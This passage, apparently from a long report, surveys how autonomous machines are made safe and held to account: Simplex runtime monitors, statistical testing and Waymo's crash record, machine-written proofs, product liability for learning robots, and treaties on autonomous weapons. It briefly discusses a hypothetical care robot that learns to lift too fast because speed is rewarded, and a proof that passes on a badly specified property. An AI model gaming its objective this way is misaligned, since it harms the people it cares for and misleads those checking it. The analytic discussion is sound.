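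Later researchers relaxed the need to prove the backup safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup's commands while the system is running. Designs of this type keep the last plan that passed the check and fall back on it if a new one fails. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Working out which states are recoverable is still the difficult part, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

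Simplex works well against collisions, stalls and overdoses, where engineers can calculate the limits of safe operation and know a safe action to take when the system reaches them. Holding fire is an obvious safe action for an armed robot, but engineers cannot calculate the point at which an attack becomes unlawful. A monitor that only prevented collisions would also have let Waymo's cars drive into the closure on Route 101, since they hit nothing there.

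### What a clean record is worth

Where nobody can calculate the boundary, engineers have to rely on testing. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 per cent and the machine completes all *n* trials, the tester can reject that value of *p* with 95 per cent confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* shows that after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

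| What the tester wants to show | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 unlawful attack in 100 | 300 attacks |
| Fewer than 1 friendly aircraft shot down in 20,000 sorties | 60,000 sorties |
| Fewer than 77 road injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer than 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

Patriot's rate in 2003 was roughly one in 20,000. Even a perfect record over that campaign's 41,000 sorties would not have shown that the system was better than that.

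The road figures are American averages for 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a policy research institute, used them in 2016 to ask whether test drives could show that driverless cars are safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a test based on deaths would require 275 million miles without one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

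Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer than showing that they are no worse. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised this estimate, along with similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for assuming a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are very few crashes. The figure of 275 million does not depend on a bell curve, so the criticism does not affect it.

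The rule of 3/n also holds only if the tests resemble the machine's later use. They roughly do for a car that goes on driving in the same city, but not for a weapon, because an enemy who learns what the tests covered will try something else.

### Waymo's 270 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had analysed more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but that calculation requires a record with no deaths. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its record includes at least one death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. Waymo's mileage is therefore too small to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

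The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are far more common. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about three instead of 58. A count this small is partly a matter of luck, but even if the true average were nine, the reduction would be about 85 per cent.

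An outside study found a smaller difference in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, though their rate in Austin was higher. The two results are compatible because most reportable crashes injure nobody. Together they are good evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers where they have driven.

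Waymo's driving record is weaker evidence about how its cars would perform outside the places where it was collected. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped (Quartz, 2026), and the company did most of this driving before it offered the public freeway rides. Waymo also keeps changing the software, so much of the record comes from versions no longer in use.

The figures also count harm rather than broken limits. The cars that entered the freeway closure in November injured nobody, so a table of injuries would not include the incident. To show whether its cars obey closures, Waymo would have to count separately how many they encountered and how many they entered.

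### Proofs that machines write

Until recently, proof took too much work for most software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, did what its specification required. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, including building the tools. The proof also assumed that the hardware worked.

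By late 2026 AI models were writing long proofs in a form that a *proof checker*, a fairly small program, can test line by line. Nobody has to trust the model, because the simpler checker tests its work, just as a simpler component checks the output of Sha's fast sorting program. It is now practical for developers to prove things about a Simplex switch, a permission system like KAoS or the code of an ethical governor, and to prove them again after each update. A buyer can demand the proof along with the software and run the checker independently. This greatly weakens the complexity argument, because a checker can go through a million lines that no single person knows.

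Formal proof does much less for the parts of a system that learn. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has an exact description of what a surrendering soldier looks like on camera. Engineers can prove that a governor blocks every attack on a target labelled "surrendered", but not that the vision system will apply the label when it should. A proof about a program also doesn't cover mechanical failures, such as a sheared pin.

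Somebody also has to specify the right property to prove. If Sha had required only that the sorted list be in order, a program that deleted every item and returned an empty list would have passed, because an empty list counts as ordered. Sha avoided this by forbidding the program to delete anything, and most programmers would spot the problem in such a simple task. The gap in Weld and Etzioni's rule about tape backups is easier to miss. The softbot could replace somebody's only copy of a file with an empty file, and a checker would still accept a proof that it obeys the rule.

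Gordon ended her paper by asking which checkable properties best express Asimov's laws, and thought much more work remained. An AI model can suggest candidate properties, but a person still has to read each one and decide whether it forbids what people fear. Careful reading matters more as proofs become easier to produce, because a valid proof that a machine obeys a rule doesn't show that the rule is well written.

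## Liability, certification and ethics charters for civilian machines

When a machine obeys a badly written rule and hurts somebody, a court can order the maker, seller or user to pay the victim. Companies that expect to be held liable have a reason to build their machines more carefully. Liability therefore affects a company much as the penalty λ affected the delivery robot, by penalising harm. Certification is closer to a hard limit, because nobody may sell or use the machine until an inspector has approved it. In the late 2000s, several governments also tried a gentler method, publishing charters and guidelines on how people should build and use robots.

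### A care robot that learned to hurry

Gorlick (2009), in *As robots become more common, Stanford experts consider the legal challenges*, asked whom a family could sue if a robot drowned their elderly mother while bathing her. A less dramatic case shows the legal difficulty better. Suppose a family buys a robot that helps an old woman out of bed. It keeps learning after the sale, and its program treats quick lifts as good ones. Over three months, it learns to start lifting before she has hold of the rail. One morning she falls and breaks her hip, although no part has failed and nobody told the robot to hurry.

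In 2007 the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro examined how existing law would apply to robots, and thought that ordinary product liability could handle many cases. Later, in Stanford CIS's *Legal Issues with Robots*, he still expected the existing legal structure to apply "for the most part", with some hard cases and new precedents. The care robot is one of the hard cases, and the outcome depends on which of three rules the court applies.

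Under *negligence*, the woman must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her fall. A maker can be negligent by failing to warn of a known danger or by not looking carefully enough for dangers. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, lists three ways to show that a maker should have foreseen a problem: it knew, a reasonable person would have known, or standard industry practice would have revealed it. If the company's test robots had also begun to hurry, she would probably win. If they had not, she could argue that anyone who rewards a robot for speed should expect it to hurry. But in 2009 the care-robot industry was too new to have an established testing standard she could point to. The family may also be partly to blame if they saw her stumble the week before and kept using the robot.

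Under *product liability*, she must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. This robot has no manufacturing defect, since it worked as its designers intended. She would have to argue that the design was defective, perhaps by showing that a simple cap on lifting speed would have prevented the fall. Under the European directive of 1985, the maker could reply that the defect did not exist when it sold the robot, which lifted gently for weeks. Her best answer is that the defect was the robot's capacity to learn dangerous habits, which it already had when it was sold.

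Under *strict liability* in its fullest form, an injured person need not even prove a defect. Asaro's example is the keeper of a tiger, who pays for any harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage. A legislature could treat learning robots the same way.

| Rule | What the woman must prove | The maker's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody was careless, and this caused her fall | Nobody could have foreseen the habit |
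| Product liability | The robot was defective, and this caused her fall | The robot was safe when the company sold it |
| Strict liability | The robot caused her fall | Hardly any |

These rules also affect how companies design their next robots. Suppose a cap on lifting speed costs £40 per robot and cuts the chance of a serious fall, over the robot's life, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. If each fall costs £100,000, the expected harm drops from £100 to £20 per robot. A maker that pays for every fall saves £80 by spending £40, so it fits the cap. But if only a quarter of victims manage to prove their case, the cap saves the maker only £20, and the maker is better off leaving it out. Rules that victims struggle to use in court therefore give makers less reason to prevent injuries.

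This is a good argument for strict liability, but Asaro saw serious drawbacks. A company facing large and uncertain damages may decide not to sell care robots, and small firms and hobbyists could not pay them anyway. Even where several parties share the blame, the law often lets a victim collect everything from the richest. Asaro expected manufacturers in that position to stop customers from modifying their robots. They might also switch off learning after sale. A robot that could not learn would be much easier to test, but it could not adapt to a woman whose balance was getting worse.

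Another problem with the tiger comparison is that the law treats tame animals more leniently than tigers, which everyone knows are dangerous. Asaro asked how anybody would establish that a robot was tame and would stay tame as it learned. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls strict liability for all AI harms a "siren song", tempting because carelessness and defects are hard to prove when nobody can read a neural network.

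Others wanted to protect manufacturers. *Section 230 Immunity for Personal Robotics* tentatively proposes copying the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A manufacturer's liability would be limited if the owner had programmed, instructed or "taught" the robot to do the harmful thing. This is fair when a customer deliberately teaches a robot to throw knives, but much less fair to the woman with the broken hip, who may have taught the robot to hurry by telling it to get on with it. Unlike someone who posts a libel on a website, she had no idea what the robot was learning from her.

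*Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, a 2020 article, offers a more promising compromise. It proposes fixed duties for companies, such as monitoring their robots after sale, fitting emergency brakes and supplying software repairs. A company would be liable if it neglected these duties and would otherwise face only the ordinary rules. The woman's lawyer could then simply ask the maker whether anyone was monitoring how fast its robots lifted people.

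### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers thought the difficulty went deeper than the choice of rule. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines would do harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
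2. With an ordinary machine, somebody does have control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal working and the maker answers for anything else. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so no manual can describe what it will do.
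4. Neither the maker nor the operator then has enough control to be held responsible.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so it must face the gap.

One of Matthias's examples is close to the care robot. He imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that learns by trying different gaits that galloping uses less battery power. It gallops into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

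The fourth step is the weakest. Sony could easily have predicted that a robot free to change its own gait might move too fast near a child, even though it could not have predicted the gallop. It could have capped the speed without knowing what the robot would learn. Matthias also observed that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, and he regarded these as a precondition of learning and not merely a flaw in the product. But if errors are certain, a company that sells the machine for use around children can hardly claim to be surprised by one. Asaro made the same point more generally, writing that unpredictability need not rule out liability if the people who introduce it can be held responsible for it.

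Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and he considered three parties who might be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might choose badly, and the more the weapon decides for itself, the less its decisions can be attributed to them. The officer who sent it cannot fairly be blamed for a choice he could neither predict nor control. The machine can't be held responsible either, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

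Lawyers can reply that the law has never made compensation depend on personal fault in every case. An employer pays if its driver hits a parked car on a delivery round, even if it chose and trained the driver well. If the driver had borrowed the lorry to visit a friend, the driver would pay. Pagallo (2011) found a fairly strong consensus among lawyers about liability for the robots then in use, and criticised exaggeration in the wider debate, but he wanted the law to recognise some acts of robots as a new source of responsibility for the behaviour of others.

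This reply answers Matthias only in part, because he treated moral and legal responsibility together. He knew that society could spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and gave the example of a remotely driven Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and the public bears the loss. The woman with the broken hip mostly needs money for treatment and care, which the law can provide whether or not anybody deserves blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

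The reply is much less convincing for weapons. Sparrow wanted someone to be held responsible for the deaths, and an army that compensates a family from public funds has not held anyone responsible. People harmed by civilian machines sometimes want the same. A company that knew its robots were hurrying and decided that paying claims was cheaper than a recall deserves punishment as well as a bill for damages, and most legal systems can punish it because it knew about the problem and had control over the robots.

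### Cars that nobody would insure

The Royal Academy of Engineering was more worried that autonomous machines would never reach the public. It judged in its 2009 report that more autonomous vehicles were technically possible but that the lack of a legal framework was holding them back, because "at present, they would be impossible to insure". Insurers need to know who will be liable and how often accidents will happen, and in 2009 nobody could tell them.

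Surgical robots faced a similar obstacle. The surgeon is usually responsible when an operation goes wrong, but the Academy thought that no single person could be blamed for the failure of a robot that had learned from past operations. It reported that this had already been a barrier to introducing adaptive surgical robots. The likely alternative was a robot that stopped learning before it reached the hospital. That made responsibility clearer, but patients lost the benefit of anything the robot might have learned from operations there.

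The Academy also asked who would certify autonomous systems, but had no answer. It expected insurance to remain difficult without a formal certification process. Machines that learn are hard to certify because they can change after they are inspected. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has since partly solved this problem for medical devices by letting a manufacturer describe in advance how it will change its AI software and test each change. The agency approves this plan along with the device. Diana Gordon's list of changes that need no new check used a similar idea, though she could prove that the changes on her list were safe.

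The Academy's complaint that people compare autonomous systems with perfection matters most for liability. Road accidents killed 2,222 people in Britain in 2009. If driverless cars had replaced every human driver and been five times as safe, about 444 people would still have died. Nearly 1,800 people would have been saved, but no one could have identified them, while the relatives of the 444 could all have sued. Claims once spread over millions of drivers' insurance policies would have fallen on a few manufacturers, so a company might reasonably have refused to sell a car that would have made the roads much safer.

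The Academy asked whether the standard for autonomous systems should be higher, and if so, by how much. It did not propose exempting manufacturers from liability, and a machine that drives better than the average person may still have a defect that its maker could cheaply repair. The Academy also expected better recording to change the argument about liability. Road accidents, even fatal ones, received only a cursory investigation compared with air and rail accidents, and insurers classed many of them as nobody's fault. Cars that record everything would let investigators assign blame for most of them. Similar records could help the woman with the broken hip if a court could make the company hand them over, because a log of every lift would show when the robot began to move faster.

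Britain dealt with the insurance problem in an Act of 2018. If an automated car crashes while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim, who does not have to understand the software. The insurer then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. A second Act, in 2024, requires a company to take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving car behaves, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is in control. These laws fill much of the gap that the Academy described, but they came nine and 15 years after its report, and most of the 2024 Act was still awaiting detailed regulations in 2026.

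### Korea's unfinished charter

Governments found it quicker to announce ethical codes than to rewrite liability law. *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008) found only a few ethical regulations that dealt explicitly with robots, but a vast number of general ones that might apply to them. South Korea hoped to be the first country with a national charter. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reported that the country's commerce ministry promised in March 2007 to finish one that year, covering the limits of robot development, the ethics of users, and standards for rebuilding and destroying robots.

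A task force of 12, including scientists, doctors and psychologists, began work on the charter. Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) reported in May that the charter would protect humans from harm and robots from abuse, and would probably follow Asimov's laws. The government planned to put it online in early June and print it in primary school textbooks. The charter did not appear in June, and its promised release date moved to the end of the year.

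South Korea's draft robot ethics charter became more practical during 2007. According to *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*, an agency report published in Dawn later that year, the drafters wanted to keep humans in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data that robots collect, and make every robot identifiable and traceable. Kim Dae-won, the professor who led the drafters, said they did not mean to restrict the development of robotics. He said military robots would need separate rules because legal liability might create a hurdle for manufacturers. This was a large omission, since South Korea had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun the year before to help guard its northern border. A manager at the manufacturers' association complained that the industry needed practical guidelines, not "a broad, non-binding declaration".

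South Korea's *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) defined its ethics charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use robots, and provided that the government "may" enact it. The Act set no penalty for breaking the charter, although it set prison terms for other offences. Anyone who opened a "robotland", a site for displaying and using robots, without a certificate of completion faced up to a year in prison, and anyone who misused the money of a robot investment company faced up to five.

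Park, Cho and Lim (2024), in *A Tough Balancing Act*, found that the charter was still a draft, with no formal plan to adopt it. Some scholars had revised it in 2018, when the Act was due to expire, but the legislature extended the Act to June 2028 without the charter. Park and colleagues suggest that the public lost interest because most Korean robots worked in factories, where few people met them, and because discussion later shifted to AI. Both explanations are plausible. The charter also had no group pushing for it, since manufacturers wanted something more useful and the ministry mainly wanted to promote the industry.

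The same Act has since gained rules that bind people. The October 2025 text (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025) keeps the article on the charter but also has a chapter on outdoor mobile robots, such as those that deliver parcels along pavements. The chapter covers safety certification, the revocation of certificates and compulsory insurance. The Academy found certification and insurance missing in 2009, and Korea introduced them when robots began to share the pavement with pedestrians.

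### Guidelines in Japan and principles in Britain

Japan's economy ministry issued safety guidelines for "next-generation" robots in July 2007. They dealt with engineering more than ethics. Makers and operators were to identify how a robot might hurt someone, reduce the risk through design, and protect against or warn about any risk that remained. The guidelines were voluntary, but specific enough to build on. Japanese companies and officials later helped develop ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, published in 2014. An independent body can test a robot against the standard, and one of the first products to pass was a Panasonic bed that turns into a wheelchair. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It would still help someone injured by a robot, because a court can consult it when deciding what a careful manufacturer does.

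The British code came from a meeting in September 2010, organised by two public research councils. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted the five rules that they had put online in 2011:

- Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security.
- People should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
- Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
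- Nobody should use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
- It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues rejected Asimov's approach because it addresses the robot, whereas the people who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law". Murphy and Woods had similarly put the duty on people a year earlier. On this view, a robot is a tool and some human will always be legally responsible for what it does, so Matthias's responsibility gap cannot arise. But Boden and colleagues assert this more than they argue for it. They accept that robots may learn and that users may make robots do things the designers did not foresee, and they leave existing law to divide the blame.

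The fifth rule is the most useful in practice. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but has none for cats or dogs, and the group thought robots should be treated like cars. A robot might carry a searchable online licence that names its maker and the person who acquired it. An injured person would then know whom to approach first, even if others turned out to share the blame. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into their robots, such as a device that gives thieves an electric shock. It noted that this was stricter than existing law, under which the owner might have had a reasonable excuse.

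The rules in the UK's "Principles of Robotics" were not intended as "hard-and-fast laws" and have never had legal force. They got further than the Korean charter because the British Standards Institution incorporated them into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. A manufacturer may ignore the guide, but a hospital buying a robot can ask for compliance with it, and a supplier that agrees is bound by contract.

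### The law in 2026

South Korea's binding AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and transport, must tell users about it, manage its risks, arrange human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could treat a fine of that size as a minor expense, so an order to correct a violation may matter more to it.

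The European Union has changed the law that would decide the care robot's case. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The care robot's maker could no longer avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold if the defect came from software or updates still under the maker's control. A court could order the maker to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if one was likely and technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove.

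This is close to Asaro's suggestion of holding liable whoever introduces the unpredictability, and it deals with most of the practical side of the responsibility gap. It does not go as far as treating the robot like a tiger, because the woman must still persuade the court that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. In many member states, the maker may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

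The EU's AI Act is designed to prevent accidents rather than deal with them afterwards. Before selling a "high-risk" system, providers must assess and reduce its risks, keep technical records and automatic logs, design for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws, which probably include many care robots.

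Until then, a European hurt by a learning machine will have better rights to compensation than before, but the rules meant to prevent the injury will not yet apply. This order is awkward but has some use, since a company that expects to pay for falls has a reason to cap the lifting speed now. Neither the AI Act nor Korea's Basic Act covers systems used only for defence or national security. The Korean drafters planned the same exception in 2007, and the British group wrote it into its first rule.

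## Treaties and codes of conduct for armed machines

The AI laws of Korea and the European Union exclude weapons, which come under the law of war. In 2009 no treaty mentioned autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applied to them as it did to rifles, and many states had to check that each new weapon was lawful. Marchant and colleagues surveyed these rules in 2011 and doubted that they would be enough. The group of eleven, which included Arkin along with a retired brigadier general and an arms-control lawyer for the US Navy, set out options without recommending one.

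### What the law already required

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 set rules for weapons that attack by themselves. A navy may not lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving its control, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. A drifting mine cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry, so the convention limits how long it stays dangerous. Marchant and colleagues thought that similar duties would apply to an unmanned submarine whose mother ship had sunk.

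Most of the law is much more general. Besides discrimination and proportionality, it requires that an attack serve a military need, that weapons not cause unnecessary suffering, and that commanders answer for crimes they could have foreseen and did nothing about. The rule on suffering has little to do with autonomy, because a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine decided to fire it. The rule has also been hard to define precisely. In the late 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed medical criteria for banning a weapon, such as killing more than 25 per cent of its victims in the field or more than 5 per cent of those who reached hospital. The United States and most other governments rejected the criteria.

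The duty to check new weapons comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. (The British campaign group Article 36 took its name from it.) A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers look at the weapon's technical description, its actual performance, and its effects on health and the environment, so they need engineers and doctors as well as lawyers. Suppose an army wants a sentry robot that shoots people who enter a strip of land along a border. The reviewers would ask roughly four questions:

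1. Does any treaty or custom forbid this particular weapon? None does.
2. Will it cause unnecessary suffering? It fires ordinary bullets, so it will cause no more than a rifle does.
3. Can the army direct it at lawful targets and limit its effects? This depends on how well it tells soldiers from other people, so the reviewers need test results from conditions like those on the border.
4. Where and how would its use be lawful? They might approve it for a fenced minefield and forbid it near a village.

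People drafting treaties and codes of conduct should also ask what an armed robot does when somebody surrenders to it. In the 1991 Gulf War, several Iraqis on Faylaka Island raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed American drone. The drone was assessing the damage from a battleship's guns, so they expected more shells.

A review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions can block a weapon or attach conditions to its use. But each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. Article 36 doesn't specify how much a weapon's software may change before the state must review it again, which matters a great deal for a machine that learns or receives monthly updates.

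Marchant and colleagues expected these principles to limit autonomous weapons somewhat, but not adequately, because the principles are ambiguous and it is uncertain whom they bind. In their view, rules work when their requirements are precise and feasible, everyone affected is involved, and the results can be measured. The law of war falls furthest short on measurement, because there is no unit for "excessive" civilian harm, and two honest lawyers can therefore disagree about whether the same attack was lawful.

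### Six things a treaty can restrict

A treaty could be more exact. Marchant and colleagues sorted existing arms-control agreements by what they restrict, to give anyone drafting an agreement on armed robots a set of options. The table lists one treaty for each kind of restriction, with a possible equivalent for autonomous weapons.

| Restriction | Existing treaty | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
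| Acquisition | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968): five states may keep nuclear weapons, and other members may not obtain them | States that already have autonomous weapons keep them, and the rest promise not to buy or build any |
| Research and development | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): no developing germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification | Engineers may write software that finds people for rescuers, but not for weapons |
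| Testing | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963): no nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water | No live-fire trials in which software picks the target |
| Deployment | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (2002): the United States and Russia each cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 | A cap on numbers, or a ban on stationing the weapons near a border |
| Transfer | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): no supplying chemical weapons to anyone | No exports of the weapons or their targeting software |
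| Use | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995): no using lasers designed to blind people permanently | An army may own the weapons but may not let them attack people |

Some of these would suit autonomous weapons much better than others. A limit on acquisition like the one for nuclear weapons would please the states that already had the machines and give the others little reason to sign. In the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

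Limits on research are difficult to write. Few if any arms treaties forbid all research that might help to make a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention instead limits work according to its purpose, and Marchant and colleagues warned that such limits are exceptionally hard to verify without intrusive inspections. Verification would be even harder for software, because a program that finds survivors in rubble may be nearly identical to one that finds soldiers in a trench.

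A ban on testing autonomous weapons could do harm. Nuclear powers tested bombs partly to develop new ones, so a ban on explosions slowed that development, but armies test autonomous weapons partly to find out whether they shoot the wrong people. If a treaty banned live trials but not the weapon, an army might rely on simulations and discover the weapon's mistakes during a war.

The protocol on blinding lasers is the most useful precedent for a limit on use. States agreed to it before such lasers had become ordinary weapons. It forbids their use and transfer but not their development or stockpiling. It allows other military lasers, such as those that measure distance, but requires armies to try to avoid blinding people with them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly forbid attacks on people while allowing Phalanx and driverless supply lorries. However, few armies had much use for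 blinding lasers, so they gave up little, whereas many now expect autonomy to be central to how they fight.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, keep, stockpile, transfer or use anti-personnel mines. A milder inter-American agreement of 1999 forbids nothing but requires its members to report certain heavy weapons within 90 days of adding them to their armed forces. A similar reporting duty would not stop a state from fielding an autonomous weapon, but it would inform neighbouring states.

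### Consent, withdrawal and groups outside the law

Marchant and colleagues noted that even the broadest of these agreements bind only the states that accept them, and that those states can usually leave. In 2010 the United States, China, Russia and 34 other states were still outside the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had joined when they felt fairly safe, announced that they would withdraw because the threat from Russia made them think they might need the mines. A state that gave up autonomous weapons in peacetime could later reverse its decision for the same reason, probably faster, because it could install software in drones it already owned.

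Treaties also affect terrorists and rebel groups only indirectly. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons require each member state to outlaw what they ban on its own territory, so the police can arrest somebody who makes nerve gas. That works fairly well when the ingredients are rare and dangerous. But a group that wants a crude autonomous weapon needs a commercial drone, an explosive and some image-recognition software, and only the explosive is hard to buy.

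The United Nations Security Council can get round the need for consent by passing resolutions that bind every UN member. It has used this power to make states keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and three of them, the United States, Russia and China, are among the leading developers of military AI. The Council is therefore much more likely to restrict what terrorists may have than what those three may build. States that do sign a treaty might also fail to comply, and it might not be possible to inspect them.

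### Four academics and a statement from Berlin

In September 2009, Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They wanted an international agreement to limit lethal autonomous robots, modelled on the agreements on nuclear and biological weapons. Their early demands included bans on military robots in space and on robotic systems carrying nuclear weapons.

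The nuclear demand was a sensible place to start, since nobody can undo a mistaken launch and a state could accept the limit without giving up its ordinary drones. It was harder to persuade the US government to accept the space demand. In 2006 the United States opposed any new legal limit on its access to or use of space, although the Obama administration later expressed interest in banning weapons that interfere with satellites.

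Part of the founders' case was Sharkey's doubt that a machine could tell whom it may attack. Asaro also asked whether robot armies would make wars more frequent. He argued that voters and governments avoid war largely because soldiers die, so a state that can send machines may try less hard to settle a dispute peacefully. Marchant and colleagues accepted that this danger was real, but replied that nobody is obliged to keep war as deadly as possible, and that a state with a just cause, such as defending itself, benefits if fewer of its people die. They recommended informing and monitoring the officials who decide on war.

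Their reply has some merit, but monitoring is a weak substitute for the fear of casualties. Asaro's argument applies equally to remotely operated weapons such as Predator and Reaper, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to limit them as well as autonomous ones.

In September 2010 ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin that considered both kinds. A majority of the participants supported a statement that such weapons were a pressing danger to civilians and to peace between states, and that the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous robot weapons should be prohibited. The ban would cover four of the six items on the menu, far more than the protocol on blinding lasers. A month later, a UN human-rights investigator urged governments to address the legal and ethical questions that lethal robots raised.

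Marchant and colleagues observed that ICRAC was small and had not yet gained the momentum to start a new treaty, but they pointed out that another private campaign had led the way to the ban on landmines. ICRAC had a somewhat harder case to make, because it was asking governments to give up weapons that had hardly hurt anybody yet. The landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost a leg, and surgeons could describe the wounds. The ban on blinding lasers showed that governments would sometimes act early, but they had scarcely wanted those weapons. ICRAC later joined Human Rights Watch and other groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began its public work in 2013.

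### The case for regulated use

Supporters of armed robots had several replies besides Arkin's argument that machines might break the law less often than soldiers. The simplest was that robots save soldiers' lives. Marchant and colleagues wrote that Americans expected their armed forces to be able to fight anywhere in the world but were increasingly unwilling to accept casualties. The population was also ageing, so there would be fewer young people to recruit. The forces therefore had a strong interest in accomplishing more for each soldier lost. Robots had already found and destroyed many roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

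Keeping soldiers safe is a good reason to use robots but a weak reason to make them autonomous. The robots that dealt with roadside bombs had human operators, who were safe because of their distance from the bombs. An army that wants robots to choose their own targets needs other reasons, such as enemy jamming, the speed of an attack or the cost of operators.

A more difficult objection for the campaigners was that nobody could say exactly what they wanted to ban. Marchant and colleagues described an autonomous weapon as a set of technologies with many other uses. The same vehicle might carry a gun one day and cargo the next, and find its own way in both cases. They also listed some awkward cases:

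- A "smart" landmine stays inert until its sensors detect the right conditions.
- A bomb glides over a battlefield until it finds an enemy vehicle, and spares cars, buses and houses.
- A swarm consists of insect-sized machines, each too simple to count as a robot, that together behave quite intelligently.

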